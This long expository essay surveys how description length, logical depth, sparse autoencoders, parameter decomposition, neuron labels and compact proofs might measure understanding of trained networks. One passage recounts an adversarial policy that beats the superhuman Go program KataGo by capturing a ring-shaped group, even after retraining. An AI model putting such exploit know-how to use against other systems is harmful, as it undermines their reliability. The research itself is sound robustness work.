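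Rounding can bring a language model down to about 4 bits per weight with little loss. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) got to about 1 bit per weight by describing a training run instead of the finished weights. The sender and the receiver start with identical copies of an untrained student network. At each step, the student generates a numbered series of candidate training texts. The sender uses a more advanced teacher network, which the receiver doesn't have, to pick one of the texts, and transmits its number. The receiver regenerates that text from a shared random seed, and both sides train their copies of the student on it, so the copies stay identical. The closer the student's probabilities for the texts are to the teacher's, the fewer bits it takes to send the choice.

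(Qiu and colleagues calculated these lengths without producing the files, since searching through enough candidates could take prohibitively long.)

They also found that among models that predicted text equally well, larger ones had shorter descriptions, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. Hardly anyone would say that we understand the larger models better than the smaller ones, which suggests that a shorter description of the weights does not mean a better understanding of the network.

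### The training recipe and AlphaZero

The hardest case for the compression proposal is a network's training recipe: the code, data and random seed that together regenerate the weights exactly. For most networks, the data make the recipe long. An image classifier's recipe has to include all its training photographs, and a language model's has to include a large part of the internet. AlphaZero needed no data set, so its recipe is shorter.

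AlphaZero is a game-playing program from DeepMind. Its network takes a board position and produces a score for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead. The program plays many games against itself, and training adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the results of the search and of the games. DeepMind's paper *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program, starting from random moves and given only the rules, reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours.

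Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, estimate that AlphaZero's weights hold megabytes of information. The rules of Go and the learning procedure would take about 40 kilobytes, if they fit in a thousand lines of code at 40 characters a line. By Kolmogorov complexity, however, they point out that AlphaZero learned almost nothing, because its weights contain hardly any information beyond those rules and that procedure. But AlphaZero worked out openings, tactics and the relative values of chess pieces that nobody had given it, so something must be wrong with that measure of what it learned.

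The recipe is also nearly the same for every game. Only the rules need to change to turn the recipe for a chess network into one for a Go network, but the resulting networks are very different, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Anyone who asks why the Go network prefers one position to another already knows the rules, so the only part of the recipe specific to Go doesn't answer their question.

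### Is the recipe the understanding worth having?

Lillicrap and Kording argue that, at least for now, our understanding of a trained network lies in its principles rather than its parameters. The principles are the architecture, the training goal, the learning rule and, for Go, the search procedure. These fit into a few small equations, and people can teach them to each other. The parameters get most of their content from the data, and nobody can usefully communicate them.

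They argue for caring about the principles on practical grounds. Someone who understands the recipe can vary it to solve new problems, while someone given a trained image classifier, with no idea how such networks learn, could use it only for the task it already does. In neuroscience, they likewise recommend asking how the brain learns to work rather than how it works.

They don't claim that the recipe explains how a network chooses a Go move, and they leave open whether anyone will ever be able to explain that. As a test of success, they suggest that a good language for describing trained networks would let us write a strong Go network directly, without training.

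They are pessimistic because the world is full of arbitrary facts, which no description can shorten, and a capable network has to store many of them. That is plausible for a network that recognizes photographs. But it can't be the only reason, because AlphaZero's weights come from a few rules and are just as hard to understand. Lillicrap and Kording say that there is no known compact way to express how good a Go position is. Strictly speaking there is one, which is to run the recipe and then apply the network to the position. They must mean that there is no compact way a person could use, in which case the time it takes to get an answer from a description matters as well as its length.

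The objection to describing only the recipe is that someone can know it completely and still be badly wrong about what the network will do. KataGo is a superhuman Go program with a public recipe similar to AlphaZero's. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat it by capturing a ring-shaped group of its stones. The researchers found this method by training another program to play against KataGo, and it worked even when KataGo used 10 million search steps per move. One of them then learned to do it by hand and won convincingly against several superhuman programs.

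KataGo's developer responded by changing the recipe, adding positions from such games to the training data. This helped somewhat, which is a point in favor of Lillicrap and Kording, since knowing the recipe made the change possible. But *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) found a new version of the attack that still won 56% of its games against the retrained program, using positions a human would have handled easily.

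Researchers have also learned things from AlphaZero's network that are not in its recipe. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) showed that one can reconstruct many human chess concepts from the network's intermediate results, though usually not completely. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched the network for concepts that did not appear in human games, and used chess puzzles to teach these concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four did better afterwards. Four is a very small sample, but the grandmasters already knew the rules of chess, and reading AlphaZero's source code would not have taught them these concepts.

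### Counting the time it takes to use a description

The recipe for AlphaZero is short, but it takes thousands of hours on specialized chips to run. The physicist Charles Bennett proposed a measure called logical depth that takes running time into account. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), he wanted the depth of a string to reflect "the amount of computational work required to expose its buried redundancy". He first considered measuring depth by the running time of the shortest program that prints the string.

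That definition is unstable. Suppose the shortest program that prints a string is 1,000 bits long and runs for a year, while another that prints it is 1,001 bits long and runs for a second. A trivial change in the programming language could make the second program shorter, reducing the depth from a year to a second. The usual definition, which *On the logical depth function* (2013) studies, is therefore the running time of the fastest program that is within *b* bits of the shortest. Bennett also defined depth by the waste in faster programs, as the blog post *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) explains. A string is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that prints it in less than time *d* could be shortened by at least *s* bits. Any quicker explanation of the string's origin then contains at least *s* bits of ad hoc assumptions.

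A string of coin tosses is shallow, because its shortest program just prints it, and a string that repeats 0001 is shallow too. AlphaZero's weights are probably deep. A program that stores and prints them is fast but megabytes longer than it needs to be, the training recipe is short but slow, and nobody knows of a program that is both short and fast. Depth therefore distinguishes the weights from both random noise and simple repetition, which Kolmogorov complexity cannot do by itself. But depth measures only time, so knowing that AlphaZero's weights took a lot of computation to produce does not help anyone find out what that computation achieved.

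### Separating structure from noise

Another proposed repair keeps length as the measure but leaves out whatever looks random. By Kolmogorov complexity, the most complex strings of all are random ones, although there is nothing to say about them except that they are random. Moshe Koppel's notion of sophistication, from 1988, counts only the structural part of a description. In the version that Finzi and colleagues give, the sophistication of a string *x* is

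min { K(S) : K(x|S) > log₂|S| − c }.

Here S is a set of strings that includes *x*, and |S| is the number of strings in it. The condition means that, once we know S, picking out *x* takes nearly as many bits as picking out any other member, so *x* is a typical member with no further pattern. The constant *c* sets how strict the condition is. For one of Dennett's pictures with 225 flipped dots, S could be the set of all pictures that differ from the clean bars in exactly 225 dots. The sophistication is then at most the combined length of the rule for the bars and the number 225, and doesn't include the 725 bits that specify which dots are wrong. A string of coin tosses has almost no sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length.

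Sophistication is the length of the rule in a two-part code, without the residual. It doesn't solve the problem of AlphaZero, although it sounds like what someone who wants an explanation would ask for. Let S be the set of weights that AlphaZero's training program could produce from different seeds. The actual weights are a typical member of S, and the program without its seed is enough to describe S. So the sophistication of the weights is at most about 40 kilobytes, and the description is again the training recipe.

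Finzi and colleagues object to sophistication in general because it lets programs run for any length of time, and with unlimited time many complicated objects have simple descriptions. Also, no one can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain limit, often no more than a few thousand.

Their alternative, which they call epiplexity, adds a time limit. Among all the programs that run within the limit, one gives the shortest two-part code, and epiplexity is the length of that program alone. They demonstrate the effect of the limit with a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. At each step, a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. The rule they use, number 54 in the standard list, fits in a few bits. Given enough time, the best way to predict the row many steps later is to apply the rule over and over. With less time that is impossible,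 and it works better to learn about the small patterns that move along the row and what happens when they collide. A program that does this is longer but needs fewer steps.

Finzi and colleagues trained networks to make such predictions, some directly and some one step at a time. At first, more computing power improved the predictions and lengthened the descriptions. Past a certain point, the step-by-step networks suddenly predicted better, and their descriptions became much shorter.

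A person who wants to know about a Go position is in a similar situation to the predictor with little time. They cannot rerun AlphaZero's training, so a longer description that gives an answer quickly is more useful to them than the training recipe. Epiplexity, however, measures the structure in a dataset, not in a network's weights.

### A series of longer and faster programs

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has suggested applying the same idea to the weights. ARC hopes to estimate how often an AI system will behave dangerously by analyzing its weights instead of sampling its outputs, and it needs a way to describe the structure in those weights to the program that makes the estimate. The researcher's 2026 post, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, uses AlphaZero as an example. In principle, a short program and a random seed are enough to determine everything about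 AlphaZero. The post suggests that a useful description might consist of that program followed by a series of others, each longer than the last but faster to run.

The post doesn't specify what these programs would contain, but one can imagine them for Go. The shortest has only the rules and the learning procedure. A longer one might also include the fact that a group of stones with two separate internal spaces cannot be captured, so the program wouldn't have to discover this by playing thousands of games. The next might add common corner patterns. Each program would include something the previous one had to learn, much as a Go textbook saves its readers time. These additions look much more like an explanation of how the network plays than the rules and learning procedure do.

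The last program in the series contains all the weights and applies them immediately. It is the longest and fastest, but it is as unreadable as the original network, so a program can be in the series without explaining anything. The researcher calls this part of ARC's plan half-baked and says that ARC does not fully understand any nontrivial problem of this kind.

Finding the programs in the middle may also be very hard. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code except which outputs it gives for which inputs. If a network's weights were scrambled this thoroughly, a short description of the computation could exist, but no one could recover it from the weights. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each new piece of structure as it appears. The training recipe isn't itself an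 explanation, but it would then help to find one.

### The target that explains behavior

If the compression proposal is supposed to explain why a network behaves as it does, it should describe the computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An account has behavioral faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatory faithfulness to the extent that its intermediate results also match the network's, layer by layer. An account that matches every step must also match the output, since the output is the last step, but many different computations lead to the same outputs. An account that matches every step doesn't need to reproduce every weight. For instance, it can ignore the order of the adding network's 512 numbers. Bushnaq and colleagues' method of splitting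 weights into simple pieces aims to describe the computation in this way.

Even with the right target, the computation, a short description can explain very little. "Multiply by a matrix, replace negative numbers with zero, and repeat" is short and true of many networks, but it leaves out the weights, which contain everything that distinguishes those networks.

The chess program Leela is a less obvious case. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) found that in many complicated positions Leela's network considers future moves on its own, though the researchers say they do not understand exactly how. So "it looks ahead" is a short, true description of part of the computation. But *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) identified 8,648 chess puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", compared with 23,601 that it solves under the same selection criteria,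 and argues that other habits from training override the look-ahead. Someone who knew only that the network looks ahead would predict the wrong moves in those positions. A description has to be specific enough to generate the intermediate results, including conflicting ones, and do so quickly enough to be useful.

People who only want to know what the adding network will do need only its input–output function, because they can check all 12,769 questions. For a language model, they can check only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so knowing the steps inside it can also help them predict what it will do. DistilGPT-2, for example, imitates GPT-2 well enough to write fluently but still gets Mary and John the wrong way round. An account of the steps inside GPT-2 would have given some warning, because most of the components it uses to find the right name are in layers that DistilGPT-2 doesn't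 have.

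## Measuring in bits how a network handles each input

Nobody can yet write down the whole computation of a language model, but researchers can try to describe what happens inside it one input at a time. Two methods, sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition, first build a dictionary of parts and then list which parts the network uses on each input. Sparse autoencoders build the dictionary from the network's activity, and parameter decomposition builds it from the weights. If the same few thousand parts keep recurring, the lists are short and a reader has to learn each part only once.

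### Sparse autoencoders

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called activations (768 of them in GPT-2). Researchers struggled to interpret individual activations, and many concluded that networks use superposition. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than there are numbers in the list by giving each concept its own pattern across many of the numbers and letting the patterns overlap.

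A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to find these patterns. Its encoder turns the 768 numbers into a much longer list, perhaps 25,000 entries, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero entry gives the strength of one feature. Its decoder contains the dictionary, which has a pattern of 768 numbers for each feature. The decoder multiplies each active feature's pattern by the feature's strength and adds the results to approximate the original activations. Training rewards a close approximation and few active features. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

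Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a two-part code for the activations. The sender transmits one copy of the decoder and, for every token, the active features. Since the receiver gets only an approximation, they define the minimal description length at a tolerance ε:

MDL_ε(x) = min { DL(SAE) : Loss(x, x̂) < ε }.

Here x is the activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. The loss can be the reconstruction error, or how much worse the language model's predictions get when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. The comparison is meaningful only if ε is fixed, because any SAE can have a shorter description if it is allowed to be less accurate.

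### Why the dictionary has to count

Suppose an SAE has 16,384 features, of which 50 are active on a typical token. Specifying which 50 are active takes about 486 bits. Their strengths take another 400 bits at 8 bits each, for a total of about 886 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 6,144 bits.

If the only goal is to have few active features, 50 is still too many. A wider dictionary can reduce the number because it has room for specialized patterns that a narrower one would have to build from several features. At the extreme, the dictionary has one entry for every input, so only one feature is active at a time. With a million inputs, identifying the right entry takes 20 bits, and there is no activation strength to send. But this dictionary is a lookup table, and the receiver needs a copy of it.

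| Dictionary | Bits per input | Bits for the dictionary | Total for a million inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (send all 768 numbers) | 6,144 | 0 | 6,144 million |
| 16,384 features | 886 | 101 million | 987 million |
| One entry per input | 20 | 6,144 million | 6,164 million |

The lookup table needs by far the fewest bits to describe each input, but its total description is the longest, slightly longer than with no dictionary.

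Ayonrinde and colleagues include the decoder in their definition but leave it out of their estimates, on the grounds that the sender transmits it only once while the feature lists keep growing with the data. This is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size. Their upper bound on the bits per token is then

L₀(B + log₂ D),

where L₀ is the number of active features, B the number of bits for each strength, and D the number of features in the dictionary. For a published SAE trained on GPT-2's eighth layer, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376.

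They compare both with a dictionary that has an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits for it. That figure seems to be a slip, because it multiplies the 7 bits by log₂ D where the formula adds them. Adding gives 2,006 bits, which is still more than the SAE needs but far less than sending the activations directly. (The comparison also favors the SAE in that it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two descriptions are exact.)

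Even 2,006 bits overstates what a lookup table would need in practice, since no dataset contains every possible sequence. A table with one entry for each of a billion tokens would need only 30 bits per token, far fewer than the SAE. But the table's dictionary grows with the data, so its length can't be ignored, and that length rules the table out.

### Features that make sense one at a time

A short description of the activations may still be unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require that the explanation of several features together be roughly the sum of their separate explanations, a property they call independent additivity. For example, "big", "blue" and "ball" combine this way into "big blue ball". If the meaning of each feature depended on which others were active, a reader of the 16,384-feature dictionary would have to learn the meanings of roughly 134 million pairs of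 features, as well as larger combinations.

For activations, an ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder only adds patterns together. A decoder that combined features in more complicated ways might need fewer bits, but Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such decoders. They look for the shortest description that a person could read piece by piece, even if a shorter one exists.

They tested the idea on MNIST's handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of many widths directly on the images, choosing settings that gave them all the same error on unseen images. They then rounded the feature strengths to about 5 bits and calculated each SAE's description length. The narrowest SAEs used many features per image and learned small fragments and dots. The widest used few features per image and learned what looked like whole digits copied from the training set. The shortest description came from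 an SAE of intermediate width, whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

Strokes seem to be the right parts for describing handwriting, but the researchers judged this by eye, on a dataset where most people would have guessed the answer beforehand. They suggest that description length could replace slow and expensive human ratings of SAEs, but showing this would require comparing the two, which they did not do. Their method also requires training many SAEs and choosing among them, which takes little compute for MNIST but a lot for a large language model.

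Two made-up cases show how counting bits differs from counting active features. In the first, two patterns, A and B, each occur on 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one feature for each pattern, or three features for "A alone", "B alone" and "both". The three-feature version always has fewer active features on average, because an input with both patterns activates one feature instead of two. This is a simple form of feature splitting, in which SAEs with larger dictionaries break a feature into narrower ones. One language model's SAE had dozens of features for the letter P in different contexts.

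If A and B are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs. The two-feature version then takes 0.938 bits per input and the three-feature version 0.954, so splitting makes the description sparser but longer. If they occur together on 8% of inputs, the three-feature version takes 0.685 bits, so a separate entry for "both" makes the description shorter.

The second case has a feature for "animal" and another for "bird". Training an SAE for sparsity favors "bird" and "other animal" instead, so that only one is ever active. As Ayonrinde and colleagues point out, it always takes fewer bits to send "animal" first and mention birds only if there is an animal, but the difference can be tiny. If 10% of inputs involve animals and half of those are birds, the description shrinks from 0.573 bits to 0.569. It shrinks by more than a fifth if 80% of inputs involve animals, but features in language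 models are rarely that common. A hierarchy like this may well be easier for people to follow, but the number of bits would barely reflect that.

### Splitting up the weights

SAEs describe the results of a network's computation at some layer, not how the weights produced them. They are also lossy. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer made a language model predict text about as badly as one trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power.

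Bushnaq and colleagues divide up the weights themselves, with a method they call adversarial parameter decomposition. They want the pieces to have four properties:

- Added together, the pieces equal the original weights.
- On any given input, as few pieces as possible matter to the output.
- Removing any combination of the pieces that don't matter, wholly or partly, leaves the output almost unchanged.
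- Each piece is as simple as possible.

Every piece is a rank-one matrix, so it responds to one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one other pattern to the result, in proportion to how strongly the first is present. A full 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 numbers, but a rank-one matrix of that size needs only 1,536 to specify its two patterns. Some rank-one pieces still did two unrelated jobs, one when the incoming pattern was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty on pieces that matter often, to make them more likely to split.

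Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to 24 weight matrices of their four-layer model, which contain about 28 million of its 67 million weights. Most of the rest convert tokens to activations. They allowed 38,912 pieces, but training left only 9,972 in use. On average, 205 of these mattered for any one token. In one layer, one piece responds to conjunctions such as "and" and "but", and another to the titles and openings of texts, especially scientific papers. Many pieces in the attention layers, which move information between tokens, are spread across several attention heads, units that researchers had usually studied separately. In a small test of whether they understood a piece, they edited one by hand and changed the model's predictions about emoticons.

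Naming 205 pieces out of 9,972 takes about 1,440 bits. Those 205 pieces contain between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the 24 matrices, depending on which matrices they come from. The full dictionary of 9,972 pieces, however, is about as long as the weights it replaces, with between 15 and 38 million numbers compared with the original 28 million. So the method doesn't shorten the description of the weights as a whole, but it does reduce how many pieces one has to look at for each token.

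These figures also leave out the work of choosing those pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues trained another network to estimate, from the model's activations, how much each piece matters for each token. Its layer sizes imply more than 500 million weights, about eight times as many as in the model it helps to explain. A receiver who gets the list of 205 pieces doesn't need this network, but anyone who wants to know which pieces the model will use on a new sentence has to run it. That selection step is no easier to understand than before.

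### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with transcoders, which are similar to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs the activations at one point in a network, while a transcoder approximates the output of part of a network from that part's input. Both use a few active features from a large dictionary. The researchers replaced all four of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, with either transcoders or their own pieces, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text.

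For the same number of active parts, the model lost less accuracy with their pieces than with transcoders. This held whether they counted active parts per matrix, active parts per layer, or total weights in the active parts. The comparison was not quite fair, because they trained their pieces to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they gave both methods the same goals, the advantage disappeared, although the transcoders still did worse when tested on a goal other than the one they were trained for.

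The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder features. To test this, the researchers gave a language model several passages that activate a piece or feature and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The pieces did well only after the researchers ignored cases where a piece mattered very slightly.

The clearest difference was in feature splitting. As the transcoders' dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number in use grew almost in proportion. But when the number of available pieces varied from half to four times the usual amount, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. This count was made slightly differently from the one that gave 9,972. The result suggests that the number of pieces depends on the model and not only on the researcher's settings, as one would hope of a dictionary of the model's real parts.

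### Ruling out one piece per input

A decomposition of a network's weights can also amount to a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine inventing a separate piece for every training input, chosen so that the piece alone reproduces the network's output on that input perfectly. Each piece matters only for its own input. One last piece makes up the difference between the sum of the others and the original weights, and matters for no input. With a million inputs, identifying the piece that matters takes 20 bits. But these pieces can be constructed without looking inside the network, so they can't explain how it works.

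For SAEs, counting the dictionary rules out this solution. Bushnaq and colleagues rule it out with the third property, which requires the output to survive the removal of any combination of unimportant pieces, including combinations that leave many of them in place. In the made-up decomposition, the remaining pieces for other inputs would add their own effects and make the output wrong. The decomposition would pass if the only test were to remove all the unimportant pieces at once, because that would leave the right piece alone with its input.

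The same requirement also identifies pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose one piece pushes the output up and another pushes it down by the same amount. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both matter.

It also lets us combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of many. If one set of pieces accounts for the first sentence and another set for the second, both sets together should account for both sentences, because the extra pieces do no harm. If explanations couldn't be combined this way, each input would need a separate one.

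Thousands of pieces can be combined in far too many ways to test them all. During training, Bushnaq and colleagues tried random combinations and used an attack that searches for damaging ones. Each step of the attack adjusts how much of each unimportant piece to remove, in whatever direction makes the output worse.

### Stronger attacks

The finished decomposition withstood weak attacks but not strong ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage as a divergence, the average extra surprise from expecting tokens to follow the altered model's predictions when they actually follow the original model's. Zero means the predictions are identical.

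| Steps of attack | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that rated all 50,277 possible tokens equally likely would diverge by at most 15.6, even measured in bits. After 160 steps, the altered model is therefore worse than this uniform model, although the attack has changed only pieces that supposedly don't matter.

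Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. Circuits that a network isn't using on some input still produce a little random interference, and an attack can line up enough of it to change the output. A perfectly robust decomposition would have to describe those circuits every time, to account for combinations that almost never occur. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest requiring it for the removals people are likely to make in practice. They also think much more robustness than they achieved is possible.

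The argument rules out lookup tables completely if the decomposition still works under every combination of removals, but the actual decomposition works under only some. It is still very unlikely to be a lookup table, because the number of pieces stays the same when more are available. However, its explanations of single inputs may not combine as well as the argument implies, and Bushnaq and colleagues say this remains unclear.

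They also acknowledge that they want a short description of the computation but instead minimize the length of the list of weights it uses, which they call "merely a proxy measure". Two pieces may each be simple and still interact in a complicated way when they feed into the same nonlinear operation, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. A list of the pieces does not show how complicated that interaction is. They have only begun to study these interactions and know of no good general measure of how simple a piece's computation is.

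### Using the network's own neurons

Both methods learn a new dictionary because researchers had mostly given up on neurons, the dictionary that every network already has. In a language model, a neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of an MLP layer, like the 512 numbers in the middle of the adding network. A 2023 study of a small language model scored neurons from 0 to 14 on how well a person could interpret them, and the median score was 0. Work in the second half of 2026 has made neurons look much more promising.

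Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that researchers, including himself, misread the early evidence for superposition. The most famous example was a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detected a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He had once found almost no neurons he could interpret in the classifier's last layer, but after he retrained it with some design improvements, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

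Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. Jobs that look unrelated often turn out to be connected. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", and during training came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and says the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as one job. A loose enough standard for calling two things related could make almost any neuron's jobs seem connected.

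More systematic tests support a weaker version of the claim. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Given only a description, another model identified which passages would activate the neuron with 95% accuracy, but the other passages were random texts, which are easy to rule out. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such predictions could have repaired.

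Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project at Anthropic, studied both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds both to the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still have different meanings on different occasions, so a dictionary might need more than one entry for some neurons.

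If most neurons have short, accurate labels, describing a network in terms of its neurons has advantages over using a learned dictionary. Nobody has to train a dictionary or choose its width, so researchers can't introduce a lookup table by making it too wide. The network already supplies everything except the labels, including the weights that specify how each neuron affects the others. There is also no reconstruction error. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* reports practical tests in which using neurons to change a model's behavior worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

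Whether neurons give short descriptions is less clear. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than SAE features. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied and increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. Their model sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts, and they removed nothing from one group that every token uses. When inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, included that group, the same procedure kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

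The same post tested 23 models with extra loss capped at 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Identifying those 286,000 neurons takes about a million bits per token, not counting their strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues' pieces take only 1,440 bits, but they describe a far smaller model less accurately, so the comparison doesn't show that neurons are a worse alphabet. The Gemma result does show that descriptions written in understandable symbols can be too long for anyone to read.

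The labels would take space too. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and a 100-character label for each would fill more than 300 novels. Bushnaq and colleagues' method also covers attention layers, which the labels would miss because those layers have no neurons of this kind.

Skeptics quoted in *Media Monitor* doubt that Cammarata's essay changes much. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton could be right even if every label is accurate, because knowing what each of 286,000 neurons responds to doesn't explain how they combine to determine the next word.

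## Proof length as a measure of understanding

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests using proofs of a network's accuracy to measure how well researchers understand it. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, without understanding how it works. Someone who does understand it should be able to skip most of those runs and still prove that its accuracy is at least, say, 95%. The shorter the proof, and the closer this lower bound is to the true accuracy, the more that person has understood.

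Each proof combines a mathematical argument with a record of a calculation. The argument shows that the calculation never overestimates the accuracy of any network of a certain design, and the record gives the result for one particular network. Because the record is much longer than the argument, Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Unlike description length, this measure takes running time into account, so a program that tries every input makes a very long proof even though the program is only a few lines long.

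### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small networks, each from a different random start, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were transformers, the design behind today's language models, with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP. Each has 8,320 weights, calculated from its layer sizes. The networks saw fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs in training and got 99.92% of all inputs right on average.

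The attention head gives each of the four numbers a score and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. A number's score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in size. Because the shares depend exponentially on the scores, each step multiplies a number's share by about 3.4. If the numbers are 10, 25, 40 and 41, then 41 gets about 77% of the attention and 40 gets nearly all the rest. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their shares, so 41 contributes the most.

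The order of the numbers hardly matters. Removing the effect of position on attention left accuracy almost unchanged. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

### Three proofs

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 0.9992.

The cubic proof needs fewer checks because the head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each number. For example, if the network answers 50 for every simpler version of the input 12, 30, 50, 20, such as 12, 12, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, then it must also answer 50 for the original. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last (where the network gives its answer) and one other. It also assumes the worst possible order instead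 of checking every order. The number of cases is now proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴, and the proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

This proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%. This is below the network's true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong if any of the simpler checks fails, even if the network gets it right. For lists of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training the language model GPT-3. The cubic proof for these lists took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy.

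The sub-cubic proof avoids going through every combination of three numbers. It relies on smaller numbers drawing less attention, whatever the last number is. If the largest number is 50, the proof might replace all the numbers up to 46 with one imaginary worst-case number. This number draws as much attention as any of them and pushes the network as hard as any of them toward a wrong answer, even if no real number does both. If the network would still answer 50, it is right on every input whose largest number is 50 and that contains no 47, 48 or 49. The proof counts inputs that do contain one of these as wrong. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this rule alone counts about 6.9% of inputs as wrong. The proof takes about 2²¹ operations, but its lower bound on accuracy is only 0.702.

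Someone also has to find how wide a gap to leave below the largest number, and the simplest way to do this takes longer than brute force. This search doesn't count toward the proof's length, because a reader only has to check that the chosen gaps work. Proof length therefore measures only how easy an explanation is to check.

The bound depends heavily on small pieces of knowledge about the network. Suppose a proof needs the minimum of *y* + (10 − *y*), where *y* lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that minimizes each term separately gets 0, because it uses *y* = 0 in the first term and *y* = 10 in the second. Someone who knows which term varies most with *y* can first move that variation into the other term, where it cancels. Doing this doubled the sub-cubic bound, from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations.

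### Counting what remains unexplained

To compare proof length with understanding, Gross and colleagues measure understanding separately. They assume that everything the proof relies on about the network's structure is correct, then count the numbers someone would still have to observe to describe its behavior completely. They call this count the unexplained dimensionality. Brute force relies on no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores to observe for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into five tables, including one for how much attention each input number draws and one for what the head copies from it. The five tables have about 12,800 entries in total, or roughly 2¹⁴.

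| Proof | Average accuracy guaranteed | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention scores approximated | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
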